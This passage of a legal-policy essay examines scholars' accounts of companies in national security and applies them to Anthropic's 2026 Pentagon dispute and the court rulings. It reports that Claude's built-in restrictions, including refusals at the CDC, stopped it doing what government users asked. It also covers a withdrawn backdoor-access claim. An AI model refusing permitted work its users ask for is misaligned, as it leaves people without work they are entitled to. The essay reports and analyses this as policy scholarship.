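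Companies also enforce security rules on their customers or themselves. In an early example, CFIUS approved the French company Alcatel's 2006 purchase of Lucent only after the companies agreed to restrict Alcatel's access to sensitive work at Bell Labs, Lucent's research arm. The merged company had to enforce that restriction internally, and CFIUS could reopen the deal if it failed to do so.

A company acts as the government's proxy when it does something on the government's behalf. Microsoft arguably did so when, at the White House's request, it shared the code aimed at Ukraine.

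The government can also use a company's products as bargaining leverage. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restrictions in July after the two countries reached an understanding on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, although the software was presumably no less useful to China's military than before.

Finally, companies can be a source of money for the government. In April 2025 the administration banned exports to China of the H20, an Nvidia AI chip, on national security grounds. By August it had reversed the ban, on condition that Nvidia and its competitor AMD give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* reports that in December the government allowed sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful, to approved Chinese customers in return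 for a 25 percent share. Eichensehr and Deeks describe the payments as a share of profits, but Persuasion and the American Action Forum's *The Push Toward State-Directed Capitalism Undermines Market Competition* describe them as a share of revenue, which costs a company considerably more. Trump explained, in remarks the Forum quotes, that the companies should pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release."

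### What the authors object to

Eichensehr and Deeks judge the new arrangements by the same public-law values that Eichensehr had applied to private cybersecurity. They argue that relying on companies reduces transparency and gives both sides reasons to break the law. It also creates a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting for another has interests of their own. For example, a chipmaker that checks its customers for links to China's army loses a sale whenever it finds one.

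Their most serious charge is that once the government earns money from a security decision, it has a reason to choose the option that brings in money, and the company has a reason to offer more. They expect conflicts of interest, possible corruption, and a country that is both less safe and poorer.

The chip payments are good evidence for this. If the H20 was dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the Treasury didn't make it safer, and if it wasn't, there was no security reason to ban it. Officials may have changed their minds about the risk and then asked for money as well, but nobody outside the government can tell. That uncertainty is itself harmful, because the next time Washington bans an export for security reasons, other countries may well assume the ban is negotiable.

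It is also unclear whether the government had authority to take its stake in Intel. The LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* says the Commerce Department inferred the power from its discretion over grants, whereas Congress had explicitly authorized the 2008 bank rescues. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could declare the deal "unauthorized, void, or voidable." The lawyer Peter Harrell, whom the LPE Project cites, thinks the government has at least a plausible legal basis for taking stakes in companies on a much larger scale than before.

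Eichensehr and Deeks propose remedies for Congress, the executive, companies and allied governments. Congress could settle the question of authority by statute, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* described the renewal of the Defense Production Act as a chance to set rules. But lawmakers were also considering using the renewal to give the president legal cover for government stakes in companies, which would make the stakes lawful without removing the profit motive. Removing it would require the executive to keep payments out of licensing decisions and companies to disclose the terms they accept. Allies also have some leverage, because European rules let governments consider whether a foreign state controls an investor. A company that Washington partly owns could therefore face closer scrutiny abroad.

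### The case for government stakes

The best argument for government stakes is that markets left the United States dependent on a rival. The United States was the main producer of rare earth magnets in the 1990s and now relies on China for them. The Council on Foreign Relations piece suggests that the government, rather than business, is responsible for securing such supplies. A private firm has little reason to keep an unprofitable mine open in case of war. An opinion article published by the IMF (2026) accepts that such policies will sometimes make the economy less efficient and treats that loss as necessary for resilience, but it warns against protectionism disguised as security.

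The argument about taxpayers is strongest for Intel. The government had already awarded most of the money as grants, so without the shares the public would have paid for the factories and received nothing if Intel recovered. But the shares give the government an interest in Intel's success while it also regulates and buys from Intel's competitors. The Pentagon is in a similar position as the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare earth miner. The American Action Forum objects that guaranteeing the company a customer for at least ten years removes its incentive to be efficient. That is probably right, but such a mine may not survive without a guaranteed customer when China can undercut its prices.

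Competition with China is a stronger reason for export controls than for selling exemptions from them. Eichensehr and Deeks accept much of this. They call the economic tools important for managing security threats and expect many of the new roles to survive under presidents of either party. They propose ways to limit the damage, and their argument does not require the government to stop using companies for security purposes altogether.

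### Who could push back

For years Congress urged the executive on, when it would normally be expected to restrain it. Deeks and Eichensehr (2024), in *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations*, argue that this should worry people. They call a government "frictionless" when both parties and both houses of Congress overwhelmingly agree with each other and with the president on a policy. Nobody then has much reason to look for mistakes. Their historical examples include the internment of Japanese Americans, the conduct of the Vietnam War and the response to the September 11 attacks, and they see some of the same danger in policy toward China. Agreement doesn't make a policy wrong, though, and a list of disasters can't show how often consensus turns out well.

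The theory fits national security creep better than the new command economy. Congress deliberately expanded CFIUS, but it never clearly authorized the Intel stake, and the H200 decision alarmed members of both parties. The article's remedies are also harder to use now. Deeks and Eichensehr hoped that companies, along with foreign governments and US states, could restore some friction. A company that needs an export license, or whose largest shareholder is the government, is badly placed to do that and would also struggle to persuade foreign customers that it is neutral.

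US states are freer to act. In *Federalism and the New National Security* (2025), Deeks and Eichensehr use the term "entrepreneurial federalism" for the many recent state laws on TikTok, foreign purchases of land, foreign-made drones and business with Russian firms. Companies and others have challenged these laws, arguing that federal law preempts (overrides) them. Eichensehr herself argued in 2022 that the CFIUS process preempts state restrictions on the deals it covers. She and Deeks accept that some state laws must give way, but they warn courts against broad rulings that would stop states from filling gaps in federal policy or challenging it. Their case is stronger for filling gaps than for challenging federal policy, because many of these laws go further than the federal government has, often in the same direction as the consensus that Deeks and Eichensehr wanted somebody to question.

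## What the two accounts say about frontier AI labs

Eichensehr has said little about AI in public. Just Security, a national security law site where she is on the editorial board, lists no articles by her in its AI catalog through November 2026. In her scholarship, she comes closest to the subject in a 2015 discussion of killer robots and the 2019 passage on selling AI to armed forces. In September 2026 she gave interviews about Harvard's new initiative. She talked to Harvard Magazine about presidential power and NATO, and in Mineo (2026), *Old global order has been ‘ruptured.’ What will new one look like?*, she agreed that the international order had ruptured. The introduction to the Mineo interview lists the emergence of AI among the initiative's subjects. She doesn't appear to have published anything on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

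Her co-author Ashley Deeks has written much more, including *The Double Black Box*, a book on AI in national security agencies. Deeks said on a Lawfare podcast that the way these systems are built would make it very hard to be confident that an autonomous one complied with the laws of armed conflict. Nothing shows whether Eichensehr agrees. The readings that follow are therefore inferences from arguments she made about other companies, and she might reject any of them.

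### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic is a frontier AI lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. American defense and intelligence agencies have used its model, Claude, since 2024. Metz (2026) reported in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that no other company had supplied the Pentagon with AI for classified systems.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with looser terms than those for ordinary customers. They could use it for offensive cyber operations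 and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers federal systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

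Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even nonmilitary business. According to WBUR (2026), the military reportedly used Claude in its strikes on Iran a day later.

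The Pentagon had a serious reason for wanting to decide lawful uses itself, since voters can remove a president who misuses the army but can't remove Amodei. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* argues more generally that companies should lead innovation while governments keep the decisions on defense. A contractual limit also has to be interpreted, sometimes when a commander can hardly wait for lawyers to agree on what "autonomous" means. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority describes a dispute over whether the limits barred Claude from an overseas operation that was already under way.

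Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. If he is right about surveillance, "lawful" is a weak limit. Anthropic also accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

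The two sides were closer than their dispute suggests. On the day of the deadline, Lawfare (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon's spokesman agreed the disputed uses would be unlawful. (Its podcast guest that day, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, filed a brief supporting Anthropic and has since joined the company.) That same evening, OpenAI's chief executive announced a Pentagon deal that, according to R Street's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, prohibited the same two uses. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) more cautiously describes OpenAI as accepting "any lawful purposes" and negotiating safeguards around the clause, such as keeping security-cleared engineers inside the Pentagon. Without seeing the contract, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had obtained the terms Anthropic wanted or only terms that sounded similar.

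### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation on March 26, and the case went to the Ninth Circuit appeals court. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to pause the other. MeriTalk reported that the court called the legal questions "novel and difficult" but thought one company's financial loss mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

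On August 27 the California judge ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after the military installed it. The government backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic had forfeited the Pentagon's trust, partly through its hostility in the press. The judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a fair process beforehand, and had no basis for calling it a supply-chain risk under that statute. The Pentagon's own conduct also counted against it, because right after the ban it was still negotiating with Anthropic and telling the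 company "we are very close here."

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The designation rests on a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority found the notice and hearing adequate and held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

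Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but they treat similar evidence very differently. The refusals the government repeatedly cited in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice.

The D.C. Circuit has good grounds for saying that the Pentagon may insist on its contract terms, and the California judge agreed that the Pentagon can choose its own supplier. But the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" seems strained, because Anthropic told its customer about the restrictions openly and the neighboring words in the statute are about sabotage and malice. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can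 Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). One reply is that contractors also build Claude into what they sell the military, so ending a single contract wouldn't have removed it. That would justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but not forbidding a contractor to use it in unrelated work, which the August ruling held unlawful.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The industry association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less sure of what counts as a risk.

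### The dispute as a test of Digital Switzerlands

The Pentagon's need for Claude gave Anthropic more bargaining power than most contractors have. Hegseth praised the model's "exquisite capabilities." Foreign leaders also treated the company as important, and France's president held what RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls a bilateral meeting with Amodei beside the G7 summit. Anthropic's position somewhat resembled parity with governments, but the company claimed only a seller's right to set terms, which Hegseth described as a veto. The Pentagon also had stronger means of retaliation. It ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts, and the company's only response was to sue.

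Neutrality fails more clearly, because Anthropic was licensing American agencies to use Claude for offensive cyber operations, which is hard to square with treating all governments alike. Its surveillance limit protected Americans, but according to the Oxford comment, neither its agreement nor OpenAI's ruled out mass surveillance of foreigners. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Eichensehr's 2019 warning about selling AI to only some armed forces fits Anthropic better than the Swiss metaphor does.

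Eichensehr's triangle of company, user and government predicts that a company will fight the government when it can credibly claim to be protecting its users. Anthropic did fight, and won in one court, but the user in this case was the government. The limits protected people the military might watch or shoot, who may never have used Claude and have no place in the triangle. One could add a fourth corner for these bystanders, but a company has even less basis for claiming to represent them than to represent its customers, who can at least leave.

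Eichensehr had hoped that competition would help keep companies in their role. In this dispute, it had at least partly the opposite effect. Hegseth could point to "many other vendors" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI signed within hours. Still, OpenAI announced that it had obtained the same two prohibitions, which suggests that the limits had some commercial or reputational value. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

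### The dispute as a test of the command economy

The later account explains the government's behavior better. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) treated the blacklisting and the Intel stake as part of one trend, and three of the five roles that Eichensehr and Deeks identify fit reasonably well.

The supply-chain role is the most visible. At a single meeting, Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security or as essential to it. The two threats are hard to reconcile as judgments about risk, but they make sense as ways to control a supplier. Defense contractors became enforcers because they had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, advised contractors to consider eliminating Anthropic's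 products entirely, which is more than the appeals court required.

The proxy role fits less well, since Anthropic was selling a tool that the military operated. But Eichensehr and Deeks worry that a proxy has interests of its own, which is close to the Pentagon's complaint. In this case the worry extended to the product, because training had given Claude values that its user hadn't chosen.

Nothing in the dispute resembles the other two roles, in which the government trades a company's products for concessions or takes a share of its sales. The chipmakers that supply the labs make those payments. Lawfare argues that the payments are illegal because the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a license.

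The government took no shares in Anthropic and no revenue from it, so the most serious criticism of the command economy, that money distorts security decisions, doesn't apply to the designation. The government pushed the company out, whereas Eichensehr and Deeks mostly describe companies being drawn in. Their account also doesn't explain why a company would risk a $200 million agreement over two clauses. *Digital Switzerlands* comes slightly closer, because it treats a reputation for resisting governments as something customers value, but Anthropic told the court that giving way would betray the purpose for which its founders created it.

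In their essay on national security creep, Eichensehr and Hwang foresaw that courts might either continue to defer or apply closer scrutiny, a prediction that neither account includes. The two courts split between these responses.

### The June directive and the September accord

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defense One reported that more than thirty people from industry and universities asked the administration to relent, citing international competition and the need to patch vulnerable networks. By the autumn, some foreigners had access to Anthropic's newest work again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a later model, Mythos 5.2, before its release. The terms on which the June directive ended are less clear.

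This episode belongs almost entirely to the command economy. The directive made Anthropic a gatekeeper that had to sort its own customers by nationality. The episode also shows why neutrality is harder for an AI lab than it was for Microsoft in the dispute over emails stored in Ireland. A lab's foreign customers depend on continuing access to a model, and the lab's home government can cut off that access with a letter. The triangle would predict resistance, because the company's users and its government were plainly opposed, but a lab already suing one department has good reason to be careful with another.

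The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on September 29, four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In practice the accord is closer to self-enforcement than to parity, even though companies and a president negotiated the commitments. The commitments are also less voluntary than they appear, because the administration had recently blacklisted a company for refusing its terms.

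Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government must go further and treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Their argument is a good one where a foreign state might steal a model, but the change would also give the government more influence over companies that may one day need to refuse its requests.

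### Where the accounts part

The 2019 account implies that a lab can refuse its home government and survive, and the later one gives reasons to doubt that. So far Anthropic has survived. The Hudson Institute, writing before the August ruling, noted that Anthropic was still serving other federal agencies, and the Pentagon was discussing Mythos with the company even while defending the ban. But Anthropic had an unusually good product and a court order in its favor, and a weaker lab might have had neither. Useful evidence will come from what contractors do with Claude in their civilian work if the September ruling stands, and from whether any lab again insists on a limit that the Pentagon has rejected. If Anthropic lost both appeals but kept its limits and most of its customers, that would strongly support the earlier account.

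A lab that sells to the American military could still claim a weaker form of neutrality, in which it offers every democratic government the same terms and protects all its customers from attack. Comparing its contracts with Washington and with allied governments would test whether the terms are the same. A harder test, suggested by Google's warnings to users about state hackers, is whether the lab would warn a foreign customer if it learned that American agencies were using its model to break into the customer's network. A lab that gave the warning would have a real claim to neutrality, while one that kept quiet would be behaving much as Kaspersky did over American hacking tools.

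The accounts also leave unclear who holds a lab to public-law values. In 2017 Eichensehr saw contracts as the usual way for a government to impose those values on companies. In this dispute, Anthropic tried to write two of them, privacy and a form of accountability for killing, into the contract, and the government demanded their removal. Neither party is a satisfactory guardian of those values. Stephanie Pell, speaking on a Brookings podcast, called a fight between one chief executive and one department "a terrible way to make public policy." Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, found Congress largely absent. The courts have ruled on whether the government could punish Anthropic, but that doesn't settle whether an AI model should be used to watch Americans or choose targets.

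A statute on either use would shift the responsibility to Congress, and Eichensehr's work on the separation of powers suggests she would want that. Without a statute, it matters whether the Pentagon publishes the limits in its AI contracts, and whether the accord's auditors report to the public or only to the companies that hire them.
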